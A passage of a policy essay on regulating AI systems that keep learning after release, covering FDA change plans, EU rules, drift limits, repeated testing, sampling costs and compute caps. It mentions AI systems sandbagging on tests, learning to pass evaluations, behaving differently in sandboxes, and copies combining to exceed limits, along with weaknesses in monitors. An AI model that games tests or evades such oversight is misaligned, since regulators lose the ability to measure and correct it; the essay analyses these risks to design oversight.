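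Developers might also imitate continual learning by issuing new versions very quickly. The second *Physical AI* survey describes a method called Learning While Deploying, which repeatedly updates a shared model with experience pooled from a fleet of robots and sends the new version back to the whole fleet. Under a freeze rule, each new version would need its own certificate. The European code suggests a minimum of 20 working days for most evaluations. If a full test took that long, a developer who tested one version at a time could release about 12 a year.

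A developer with enough money could instead submit a version every night and have many tested at once. Users would get daily updates, each about a month old. This would be expensive, but the rule would still work, because the regulator would examine each version before it ran and could refuse the first one that crossed the line. The greater danger is that an overworked regulator would start approving small changes after a brief check. Many small changes can add up to a large one, so the regulator would have to compare each version with the last fully tested one and repeat the full test once the total difference became too great.

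## Approving the limits of change in advance

If most updates to a system are small and alike, a regulator could approve them as a group before release instead of testing each one afterwards. The developer would submit a snapshot of the system and a plan stating what it may learn, how the developer will check the results, and which changes need new permission. In the notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues, the regulator would approve a set of states around z₀, and learning would be lawful as long as the system's state z stayed inside that set. Users would get improvements without waiting weeks for each test. But the regulator would have to choose a set that contained no forbidden state, and notice when a system left it.

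### Change plans for medical devices

The FDA has the most developed version of this idea. It found locked algorithms too restrictive, so it now lets manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with a new device. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the three parts a plan should contain, and the current edition, reissued in August 2025, keeps them.

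The manufacturer first describes the planned modifications and the performance it expects from each. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the FDA wants only a "limited number" of modifications, each described specifically. Staff may install the updates by hand, or the software may make them automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning".

The second part is a protocol for each modification, describing how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and send out the update. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and tests the device on data not used in training, generally from different hospitals or clinics.

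In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will limit the risks. Under the FDA's 2023 draft, the manufacturer would also be asked to explain how one modification affects another and what their combined effect is, according to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2023). A superintelligence regulator would most need to know the combined effect, because individually harmless changes may be harmful together.

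Once the FDA has authorised the device and its plan, the manufacturer checks every later change against the description and the protocol. If the change fits both, the manufacturer records it and goes ahead without a new application. If the plan doesn't describe the change, the ordinary rules apply, and significant changes need a new application. The manufacturer will probably also need a new application if the plan describes the change but the retraining fails or the device misses a pass mark. Departing from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can then seek to have it seized. Healthcare Dive explains that changes made under a plan must also stay within the device's intended use.

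### One device and its plan

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it together with a change plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), a group that includes IMVARIA staff, describe the first update under that plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*.

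Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it falls back on version 1 if those details are missing. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The protocol required evidence that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 at either detecting the disease or correctly clearing patients without it. Version 2 detected 44.6% of cases, against 41.0% for version 1, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the other patients, against 86.6%. These gains are too small to prove improvement, but the results rule out a 10-point loss.

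Fibresolve's pass marks are minimums, whereas a ban on superintelligence would need maximums, which are harder to check. Detecting the disease proves that a device can do it, but an assistant that fails a task may either lack the ability or be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

Fibresolve also didn't learn in use, because its engineers built version 2. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 devices authorised in 2024, of which 28, or 16.7%, had change plans. A device with a plan doesn't necessarily learn by itself, and Healthcare Dive's coverage of the December 2024 guidance reported that AI devices then on the market were locked. The FDA therefore has experience of approving plans, but apparently very little of supervising devices that change themselves under one.

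### The EU's exemption for planned learning

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before such a system goes on sale, a conformity assessment must show that it meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this definition still stands after the amendments of July 2026. For systems that continue to learn, the pre-amendment wording of Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, says that changes are not substantial modifications if the provider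 determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the changes must also be assessed at that stage, so declaring them isn't enough.

Nobody has yet had to rely on this exemption. The amendments postpone the duties for high-risk systems to late 2027 or 2028, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a European think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

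CERRE reads the exemption as covering only learning that stays within the limits of the original risk assessment. That gives providers a reason to define the assessment broadly, to leave more room for later changes. Article 3(23) refers to an assessment "carried out by the provider", whereas the FDA reviews each plan itself. A ban on superintelligence should follow the FDA's approach, because a developer with a system near the forbidden level would have a strong reason to set generous limits.

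Even well-drawn limits can fail when systems depend on each other. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system rates the risk of surgical patients and another uses the rating to decide when to alert the ward. The first provider recalibrates its system on newer patients, as its plan allows, and the ratings become more accurate. The second system, though unchanged, may now work less well because its provider tested it with ratings that meant something different. Both systems have stayed within their limits, but their combined behavior has changed. A regulator would face the same difficulty with AI agents that hand work to one another, and their combined abilities could grow as well as decline.

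### Pre-approved changes in the draft treaty

The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies advance approval to training. Under *Article IV*, anyone planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP (a count of arithmetic operations) must first report it to the treaty's inspection agency and include the training code and an estimate of the computing power. The agency then pre-approves "a set of small modifications" that the developer may make to the training procedure during the run. The developer reports each modification when it happens.

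This clause limits the training procedure but not the abilities a model may gain from it. An engineer might have permission to slow the rate of learning or replace a faulty batch of data, and the approved procedure could still produce an unexpectedly capable model. To guard against this, the agency can separately ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during or after the run, and can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities.

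The drafters don't define "small". They also treat 30 days without a reply from the agency as approval, unless the agency asks for more time. That default is risky for an agency with too few staff. The drafters could extend the clause to a released model that keeps updating its weights, which the treaty already counts as training, but not to one that learns only from its notes.

### Limits on measured drift

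A regulator who cannot list every permitted change might instead limit total change. Barez, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, suggests requiring a released model to stay within a measurable distance of the state that evaluators tested, with automatic re-evaluation if it drifts too far. He includes this among several ideas that nobody has fully developed. The main difficulty is choosing what to measure.

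The simplest measure is the distance between the old and new weights. If θ₀ is the list of weights when the system was tested and θₜ is the list now, the distance is √Σ(θₜ,ᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)². A computer can calculate this quickly, but the distance is a poor guide to behaviour. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, changes many weights and leaves every output the same. A much smaller change could weaken the model's refusals. The distance also stays at zero if the system learns only by writing notes.

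Testers can compare outputs instead. For a question x, the distance between the tested snapshot (p₀) and the current system (pₜ) is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible answers y, ½ Σ |pₜ(y | x) − p₀(y | x)|. It ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). If the snapshot refused a dangerous request 99% of the time and the current system refuses it 94% of the time, the distance is 0.05, counting only whether the system refuses. The comparison also works for changes in memory if testers load the system's notes first. But an average over many questions can hide a large change in one of them. If the answer to one question out of 10,000 changes completely and the rest stay the same, the average distance is only 0.0001. A limit should therefore apply to the question with the largest change as well as to the average.

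Output distance also counts harmless changes. An assistant that adopts a company's writing style may alter nearly every sentence it writes without gaining any ability. For a prohibition, the most relevant measure is the rise in tested abilities, and a sudden jump in output distance is more useful as a warning to test those abilities early. None of these measurements can guarantee how the system will change next, because that would require mathematical conditions on how it learns.

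### Fixed safety parts and learning parts

Barez also suggests separating a system into "stable" components, which hold its safety behaviours, and "plastic" ones, which learn. This would be difficult with today's networks because, as he explains in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else.

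Developers can partly limit how a system changes by freezing the main network and training only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Removing the adapter restores the tested network exactly, which makes mistakes easy to undo. But while the adapter is in place, it can alter any answer, including a refusal, so the system's behavior can still change even though the main network doesn't.

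Another option is a fixed filter outside the learning system that checks its inputs and outputs. Pacchiardi and colleagues think filters will remain useful for things that learning doesn't affect, such as toxic language. However, developers tune monitors on the released version, so a monitor may later miss new kinds of failure or raise false alarms about requests that the system has since learned to handle. A filter may also catch a new ability too late.

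A fixed safety component may preserve refusals, but it doesn't limit how capable the rest of the system becomes, which is a more basic problem for a ban on superintelligence. Separation would be more useful for protecting the plan's tests, ceilings, logs and off switch for learning. These should all sit in parts that the learning system cannot edit. Otherwise an assistant with permission to improve its own software could change how the regulator measures it.

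### A draft plan for a general assistant

In the earlier invented case, the legal limit is 95 fields out of 100, and the assistant far exceeds the experts in 60 and learns by writing notes and skill files. Its developer might propose the following plan, also with invented figures.

| Part of the plan | Draft terms |
|---|---|
| Permitted learning | Facts about users and their work; corrections of errors; skill files for writing, scheduling, spreadsheets and ordinary programming |
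| Learning outside the plan | Weight updates; skill files for breaking into networks or for AI research; sharing skill files between customers |
| Measured abilities | All 100 fields, plus network intrusion, AI research and long projects without supervision; monthly tests on 200 copies with their notes loaded |
| Ceilings | 70 fields; a 10% rise over the release score in any of the three extra abilities |
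| Stopping rule | If a tested copy reaches a ceiling, or the developer misses a test, every copy stops learning and returns to its state at the last passed test; learning resumes only after a full new test |

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend "circuit-breakers" of this kind, which pause or roll back learning when monitors can no longer predict how the system will change. They also propose "gated adaptation", which would prevent a system from accumulating more experience than anyone can reliably forecast. The developer could add this limit by deleting the skill files every six months.

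The plan would have caught the earlier hypothetical system, which went from 60 fields to 96 in six months. At a steady six fields a month, it would have reached 66 at the first test and 72 at the second, when the plan would have stopped its learning. The ceiling is far below 95 because a system keeps learning between tests. A copy that scored 69 on one test could reach 75 before the next.

Sampling is a weaker point. If one copy in 10,000 had an unusual history that took it past a ceiling, a random sample of 200 would have only about a 2% chance of including such a copy. The developer could improve the odds by choosing the copies with the most skill files or the heaviest use, but only if unusual abilities tend to come from heavy use.

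### How permitted steps add up

The ceiling of 70 limits the total number of fields, but a developer might prefer a limit on the size of each update. It could ask for permission to make any weekly update that adds no more than one field to the previous week's total. Under this rule, 35 lawful updates could take the assistant from 60 fields to 95, even though the rule seems stricter than a ceiling ten fields above the starting point.

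If a rule lets each update move the system by at most ε but doesn't limit the number of updates, then after n updates the system can be as far as nε from where it started. A regulator who wants a fixed limit L has to require that the system never be more than L from the original snapshot. Under the draft plan, the tenth one-field update would reach that limit, and learning would stop.

Measurement error is another reason to compare with the original. If the test is accurate only to within three fields, it can't reliably detect a one-field step, so each weekly comparison may show no clear change. A ten-field difference from the first snapshot is much easier to see. Fibresolve's update was too small to distinguish from no change with 300 patients.

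The same device shows how a fixed standard can stop a gradual decline in performance. Suppose each new version's detection rate was five percentage points lower than the previous version's, but it still passed its comparison with that version. Detection would fall from 41% to 36%, then 31%, then 26%. Under the plan, however, an updated device must also meet the endpoints set for the original, which Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say include a detection rate above 30%. The version at 26% would therefore fail. Their study compared version 2 with version 1, which was both the original and the previous version, so it doesn't show which of the two a version 3 would have to match.

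Approvals can also move the starting point for later comparisons. Makers bring many US medical devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has a change plan, makers must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. But once the FDA has cleared a changed version in a later application, makers can use that version as the standard for the next device. This is reasonable for a lung scan, because the FDA has examined the new version. In the draft plan, allowing ten more fields after every full test would raise the ceiling from 70 to 80, then 90, then 100, and 100 is above the forbidden level. The regulator could accept a new snapshot for measuring drift, but should keep one ceiling that no later approval can raise.

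### Abilities that nobody listed

The main objection to change plans is that they suit products with one defined task. Whatever Fibresolve learns, it can only indicate whether a patient has a particular lung disease, so the manufacturer can list the ways it might go wrong. An assistant's text and actions can serve almost any purpose. CERRE raises the same objection in legal terms. The EU's test for substantial modification compares a changed system with its initial assessment, but general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment for a defined purpose.

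A superintelligence regulator could supply that starting point by testing the snapshot in all 100 fields. Testing every field would also catch some unexpected improvements. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that improving one ability can improve others that seem unrelated, and cite the finding that adding computer code to a model's early training data improved its reasoning in ordinary language. If the assistant's permitted programming skills made it better at law or chemistry, the monthly tests could detect the change because they would cover those fields.

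These limits would not catch an ability outside the list. Imagine that the assistant writes skill files for scheduling, as the plan allows, and gradually learns to divide a large project among 40 copies of itself and combine their work. The monthly test examines one copy at a time, and the score rises only from 60 fields to 64. Together, the 40 copies far exceed the experts in 96 fields, so customers are using a superintelligence even though the developer has followed every term of the plan.

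The regulator can add a test for groups of copies once someone has thought of the need for one. It could also keep some tests secret and change them every month, to measure more abilities than the plan lists. The law could follow the FDA's approach and treat any significant unlisted ability as a departure from the plan, which would put the legal risk on the developer. These measures are all worthwhile, but each depends on somebody noticing the ability.

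A stricter plan could let the assistant learn facts about users but not save skill files. This would leave less room for surprises, but it would require the same difficult distinction between facts and methods as a partial freeze. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that testers can run comprehensive tests after each learning step for systems that learn well-defined tasks. They consider this impossible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user, because there are too many tasks and too many copies. A regulator could therefore approve a fairly generous plan for a warehouse robot that learns new routes. For a general assistant, the ceiling would have to be low enough to leave a margin for abilities that no one has listed, and there is no established way to calculate that margin.

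## Testing the running system again and again

Regulators can measure how a general assistant has changed even if they cannot predict how it will change. Supporters of repeated testing would therefore make permission temporary. A learning system's certificate would lapse unless somebody tested the running system, just as a pilot's medical certificate lapses unless a doctor examines the pilot again. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Barez wants evaluators to report how long their findings stay valid. He also suggests "continuous certification", in which regulators can see a model's behaviour in real time. Pacchiardi and colleagues point to a similar idea in medicine from Vokinger and colleagues, who argued for monitoring devices after approval and running standardised tests on them as they learn.

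An expiring certificate puts the burden of proof on the developer. Once the certificate lapses, the developer must stop running the system until they have shown that it is still legal. If the certificate had no end date, the regulator would have to show that the released system had become illegal.

Frequent tests also allow a smaller safety margin. In the earlier example of a system that improves by 2% a week towards a forbidden level of 100, a certificate lasting a year required a score of 35 or less at release. The highest safe score rises to 59 with a test every six months, 77 with one every three months, and 92 with one every four weeks. But the system keeps learning while testers work. If each test takes four weeks and the next begins at once, the regulator may be relying on results for a version of the system that is eight weeks old, and the highest safe score falls to 85.

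### Simulating long use before release

Nobody can test every copy of a general assistant after each step of learning, so Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying "trajectories", the paths along which a system's behaviour can develop, first in simulation and then in use.

Testers run the simulation in a "trajectory elicitation sandbox", a controlled environment where they give many copies of the system long histories of use in parallel. Testers can write the inputs themselves, which suits planned attacks. They can simulate users who react to the system's answers, so its answers affect what it receives next. They can also let the system choose its own next input, such as which tool to use. After each round, the system gets feedback from a fixed rule, a simulated person or its own review of its work. It then learns through the same mix of context, memory and weight updates as it would after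 release.

The testers pause learning at regular intervals and run ordinary tests of the system's abilities and behaviour. For CodeBot, they might run 1,000 copies through six simulated months. They could give 800 copies ordinary programming work, pair 100 with security researchers, and give the last 100 to users who repeatedly try to get past its refusals. Testing every copy after each simulated month would take 6,000 tests.

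The results would show how often ordinary use leads to dangerous behaviour and how much effort an attacker needs to push a harmless copy that far. Pacchiardi and colleagues also want to know whether a system's abilities can grow indefinitely and, if not, where they stop. That question matters most for a prohibition, because a system whose abilities stop growing far below the forbidden level needs less testing later.

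A regulator would learn more from a sandbox than from the month of trial work suggested earlier for a single test, because the sandbox includes hostile users and systems that choose their own tasks. But simulated programmers make only the kinds of request their designers thought of. A system that recognises the sandbox may also choose different tasks there than it would outside, and Pacchiardi and colleagues warn testers to watch for this.

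### Forecasting where an instance is heading

Developers can use the sandbox results to train a monitor, a separate model that forecasts how an instance will change. Each training example combines an instance's state at one moment, the inputs it received afterwards, and the abilities and behaviour that testers later measured. The monitor learns from these examples which states and inputs tend to lead to which changes, so its builders would not need to understand the billions of numbers in an instance's state. After release, the monitor could estimate the probability that an instance's skill at network intrusion will pass a ceiling within a month.

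The forecasts would have to be calibrated. If the monitor gives 1,000 instances a 10% chance of exceeding the ceiling, about 100 should exceed it. The monitor should also raise an alarm when an instance becomes hard to predict or when somebody seems to be steering it. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect simulation to be more useful against gradual change through ordinary use, and forecasting against deliberate manipulation, which a monitor might detect as it happens.

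The paper gives one working example of forecasting, which covers the mildest kind of learning. Bigelow and colleagues built a statistical model that predicts how a language model will behave as evidence accumulates in its context. Forecasting a month of learning through memory or weight updates is harder, partly because the monitor must also predict what users will ask, which depends on the system's earlier answers. Long forecasts may also fail if tiny differences between instances grow quickly, or if a system can settle into stable patterns that never appeared in the sandbox.

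A regulator could use a monitor to decide which instances to test first, but should not accept the monitor's forecast in place of a test.

### Checking the mechanisms behind refusals

Barez suggests looking inside the network as well as testing its behaviour. Interpretability researchers study how neural networks produce their outputs, and they try to identify features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a harmful request. A circuit is a set of connections through which features affect the output. If researchers knew which features and circuits produce refusals, an inspector could check whether they were still in place after an update. Barez compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while its engine rebuilds itself.

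He expects such checks to take less work than behavioural tests. An inspector who knew that 50 features produced refusals could examine those 50 instead of trying many prompts. The inspector could also run the check on every batch of updates, whereas full tests take too much work to run that often. The check could give early warning, because a refusal circuit might weaken considerably while the model still passed most behavioural tests.

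Nobody can yet reliably inspect a network's internals as it learns. Current methods describe a network that isn't changing, and researchers lack mature ways to follow a feature through training. Barez calls for "differential interpretability", which would show whether a particular feature had survived the last million updates. The tools would also have to be automatic and use little compute, since people could not inspect circuits by hand after every batch.

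Even good tools of this kind would help only indirectly with a ban on superintelligence, because the ban concerns abilities. An inspector looking for new abilities would have to find mechanisms that formed after release, which no list made at release would include.

In a system that learns through notes, an inspector who checked only the weights would find the refusal circuit intact, even if a note contained an instruction to treat every request as authorised. The inspector would have to load the notes and see whether the refusal features still became active.

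### What sets off a retest today

A policy of repeated testing needs a retest trigger, a rule for deciding when the next test is due. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the research non-profit METR, nine developers' policies already include a provision on how often to evaluate.

The table below compares five sets of rules: Anthropic's current policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the European code of practice for general-purpose models, and SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most advanced models. Some call for a report or a review, which does not have to include a full new test.

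| Rules | What calls for a new assessment | Would gradual learning in use be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A report on all public models every three to six months; an extra analysis when the company publicly deploys a significantly more capable model | Yes for the regular report; probably not for the extra analysis |
| OpenAI | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly cross a danger threshold not covered by existing safeguards | Possibly, if OpenAI treats the learning as an update |
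| Google DeepMind | A new model's first external release; later versions with material gains in ability | Not clearly; a new version would |
| European code | Reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds; a six-monthly update for the most capable models, with exceptions | Yes, if the developer notices a material change |
| SB 53 | Release of a new frontier model or a substantially modified version | Probably not; a new version would |

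Anthropic treats public and internal models differently. A public model gets the extra analysis when Anthropic decides to deploy something significantly more capable, and nobody makes that decision when a released model improves through use. For a model used inside the company, Anthropic promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that certain risks from the model significantly exceed those already analysed. So an internal model that became riskier by learning would trigger a new analysis, while the same change in a public model might not be analysed until the next regular report.

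OpenAI counts "significant new features" of an existing model as a possible reason for a fresh assessment, so switching on continual learning would probably qualify. It also covers incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. A year of tiny updates might add up to such a gain, but someone would have to measure the total. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

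In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It now typically checks for material gains when a post-training run ends, but a system that learns continuously may never reach that point. Google DeepMind also uses monitoring after release and may test more often if progress outpaces its safety buffer, but neither practice sets a date for the next full test. It does promise periodic reviews of models that can evade basic oversight. These reviews concern misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

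The European code fits gradual learning best, because a material change in capabilities can require an updated report whatever caused it. SB 53 fits less well, partly because it selects models by the computing power used to train them. The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend warns in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that training computing power becomes a less reliable guide to a model's ability if the model can learn more from each user. A model trained with too little computing power for the law to cover could later become capable enough to deserve regulation.

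Requiring tests only when the version changes can also lead to too many tests. Wilf-Townsend notes that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, updates its Tab model several times a day. Nobody could complete a four-week test for each update. A prohibition would do better to schedule tests by both elapsed time and the system's experience, for example by requiring one every three months or after every million interactions, whichever came first. A new tool or a jump in measured ability could require an earlier test.

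Testing very often may make the tests worse. Anthropic (2026) reports that the company once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because staff were improving their methods for drawing out the model's abilities. In October 2024, the company lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

OpenAI addresses this problem by running automated "scalable evaluations" for frequent releases and checking their results with slower "deep dives", which may involve outside experts or laboratory studies. A regulator could run the automated tests every month and order a deep dive once a year or after a suspicious result. Developers can act quickly on new results. OpenAI concluded one night, from evaluations over the previous few days, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day.

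### The cost of testing a million instances

These rules were designed for companies with a modest number of models. In the conference talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2025) asks what would happen if every Fortune 500 company had its own model, updated every minute, for a total of 720,000 updates a day. She also imagines that half the world's adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives, for a total of roughly three billion instances. She argues that current evaluations are too expensive to repeat continually.

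Suppose a company runs one million personalised instances and each test costs $1,000. Testing every instance once would cost $1 billion, and testing them all monthly would cost $12 billion a year.

The regulator might test only a random sample. Suppose one instance in 10,000 has become dangerous, or 100 in all. The chance that n random tests miss every one of them is about (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this must fall to 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999), or about 30,000. A round of tests would then cost $30 million, which a large developer could afford.

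But the sample would contain only about three of the 100 dangerous instances, and the other 97 would keep running. For a 95% chance of catching all 100, testers would have to examine about 999,500 of the million. If 30,000 tests found nothing, the regulator could be fairly confident that no more than about one instance in 10,000 was dangerous, but that could still mean 100 dangerous instances. Regulators often accept a low rate of faults in ordinary products, but a prohibition on superintelligence is meant to prevent even one dangerous instance.

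Test errors make these figures worse. If a test recognised a dangerous instance only 80% of the time, the regulator would need about 37,400 tests for the same 95% chance. If it also wrongly flagged one safe instance in 1,000, that round would produce about 37 false alarms and three correct detections, and investigators would have to look into all of them.

Forecasting monitors could improve the odds of testing a dangerous instance. If a monitor ranked the million instances by risk and half of the dangerous ones were in the top 1%, testing those 10,000 instances would cost $10 million and include 50 dangerous ones. A random sample of the same size would include one on average. The regulator should still test some instances at random, because the monitor may consistently miss a certain kind of danger.

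Finding one dangerous instance can also lead investigators to others. If it became dangerous because of a skill file that customers had shared, the developer could search every instance's memory for that file. The search would miss instances that had gained the same ability in other ways.

A single central model would avoid much of this expense, but a dangerous change would reach every user at once. If that model kept separate memories for different users, the sampling problem would return.

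### When tests become training material

A system that learns from every interaction may also learn from its tests. Barez warns that it could learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe. Chan makes a similar point about overfitting, in which a model adapts so closely to the tests it has seen that its results no longer predict how it will perform elsewhere. Under a prohibition, a high score brings restrictions, so a system that had learned this might deliberately score low.

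If the developer hosts the system, testers can stop it learning directly from the test. They copy the instance with its notes, switch off learning in the copy, test it and then delete it, so the original instance never receives the questions.

Tests can still influence a system indirectly. If engineers try ten learning methods and keep the one that produces copies of the system that pass the tests, they have in effect fitted the system to the tests. Test questions may also appear online, where the system can find them. Testers would therefore need new questions for each round, which would add to the cost.

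Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which depends less on knowing the correct answers. Testers change a question in a way that should not affect the answer, then check whether the answer stays the same. For example, a self-driving car should follow traffic laws the same way by day and by night. That remains true after the laws change, so testers can spot an inconsistency without a new list of correct answers.

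A regulator could use the same idea to look for deliberate underperformance by giving the system the same task twice, once as a formal examination and once as an ordinary customer's request. A much lower score on the examination would suggest that the system was underperforming deliberately. Chan says that researchers have not yet applied metamorphic testing to continual learning, and that it probably won't be enough on its own.

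### Access to users' private information

Testing a personal assistant can mean examining what it has learned about its user. Barez argues that auditors would need continuous access to a system's training data, its current weights and the way it updates them. That access could expose a family's medical worries and arguments about money, or a company's contracts and unreleased products. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual instances could raise real privacy concerns.

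Legislators could require testers to work on the developer's computers and give the regulator only the scores. This would protect users better, but the regulator would have to trust the developer to load the right instance and report the scores honestly. Investigators might also be unable to explain an unusual score without reading the notes. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend, as an additional safeguard, memory that people can read. Readable memory would make such an investigation easier but would also make it more intrusive for the user.

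They also suggest borrowing from drug safety, where authorities watch for side effects across many patients. An AI regulator could collect reports of strange behaviour without inspecting any user's AI memory. But people can report a problem only after it has appeared, which may be too late if the system is powerful enough to resist being switched off.

### Who has to retest

Some commentators want regulation to apply to AI companies instead of to each model. A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, makes the case for this "entity-based" approach. The law would regulate a company's policies and practices, which could include how it tests its systems and responds to the results.

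Continual learning makes this approach more attractive in one way, because a company keeps its legal identity while its models change. Nobody has to decide whether a million small updates have produced a new version. The law could require the company to maintain a testing programme, record what its systems learn, and stop them learning if a test is late. Inspectors could then examine a few companies instead of millions of instances. The companies also have the necessary knowledge. Wilf-Townsend explains that the people who know most about developing advanced models are often those who create the models' abilities and safeguards.

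He objects that continual learning could separate this knowledge from control. He imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent's ordinary use gradually changes it until it discriminates against clients. The agent caused the change unintentionally and may have had no way to detect it. The developer had more expertise but did not make the change. The software company knew the industry's particular risks and chose to adapt a general tool for it.

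The same could happen with dangerous abilities. Wilf-Townsend suggests that a model used in a pharmaceutical company or a university laboratory might slowly get better at helping someone build a biological weapon. Rules about the developer's conduct during the original training would miss that change. He still sees other good reasons for entity-based regulation, and presents continual learning as a challenge to it.

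Legislators could instead make users liable. Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding people responsible if they intentionally modify a model to do something illegal. But such people may be hard to find or unable to pay damages, so the threat of a lawsuit may not deter them. Damages would be even less useful after a catastrophe. It would also be harsh to punish the insurance agent for a change that only an expert could have noticed, so the main duty to retest should not fall on most users.

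### Hosted systems and users' own machines

How much control users gain depends on where the system runs. If the developer hosts it, users supply the experience, but the developer's computers carry out every update. The developer chooses the learning method and holds the current state of each instance, so it can copy an instance for testing, restore an earlier snapshot, or stop all learning at once. Wilf-Townsend's objection is therefore weaker for hosted systems. Legislators can reasonably require the host to retest, and can place a similar duty on companies that retrain a model for a particular industry.

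Repeated testing does not work well when users run the system on their own machines. The developer may not know that an instance exists, and cannot copy it or switch it off. The law could require software that tests the system and reports the scores, but the owner could remove the software or have it test a different copy. Distributing the tests could also expose the questions to a system that is still learning. Inspectors could visit a few large data centres, but not millions of homes and offices.

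Wilf-Townsend thinks regulators may respond by examining individual instances or by regulating how developers allow their models to change. For systems on users' own machines, only the second approach looks practical. A law could forbid developers to distribute a system near the forbidden level with learning switched on. But anyone who has the weights can add a memory or train the model further, so the regulator's last good opportunity to test the system is before the developer distributes them. The regulator has to rely on that single test, with a margin wide enough for whatever users may later teach the system.

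## Limiting the computing power used for learning

A law could avoid many of these difficulties by capping the number of arithmetic operations used for learning, regardless of what the system learns. Computing power is easier to measure than ability, because training an advanced model takes an enormous number of these operations on expensive chips.

Scher and colleagues limit the computing power used for learning in the example agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. They would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. The same team's MIRI paper, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, explains that testing the finished system may be too late, because a dangerous one may be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate the number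 of computing operations (FLOP) before training begins, and inspectors can check the figure by monitoring the chips.

### The limits in the two drafts

The MIRI agreement closely resembles the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and uses the same thresholds. Both ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as well as post-training runs, which continue the training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP. Developers must report runs above 10²² FLOP in advance, and inspectors may monitor them. Smaller runs need no permission.

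Developers already exceed these limits. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models with public weights, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs around a million dollars. It chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce superintelligence. It admits to "taking a gamble" that 10²⁴ FLOP would be too little to produce it with the methods and data available before the agreement.

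People could keep using the models they already have. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have public weights, so nobody could enforce a ban on using them. The limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training should at least stop people from changing them very much. Scher and colleagues had these older models in mind, but the wording also covers new ones, so the limit applies to any learning that changes a released model's weights.

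Both drafts enforce the limits by controlling chips. They place any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip, under inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a fast enough connection, or work on a task together over a network.

Limiting the computing power used for learning would partly address systems on users' own machines, which inspectors cannot visit. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. A home computer training nonstop at its rated speed would therefore take roughly one to three years to reach 10²² FLOP. If a few hundred owners linked their computers to train one model, they would probably form a cluster that the rules cover, but inspectors would still have to find it. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably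 could not reliably monitor even a cluster of 16 H100s.

The two drafts differ more in how they would supervise training than in how much they allow.

| Subject | MIRI agreement | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | A technical body, with the United States and China each holding a veto | An international agency |
| Permission for runs above 10²² FLOP | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site | Approval by the agency, or 30 days without a reply |
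| Information due before the run | Training code, all training data and a FLOP estimate | Training code and a FLOP estimate, with supervised access to data |
| Training methods in monitored runs | Only methods on an approved list | No approved list |

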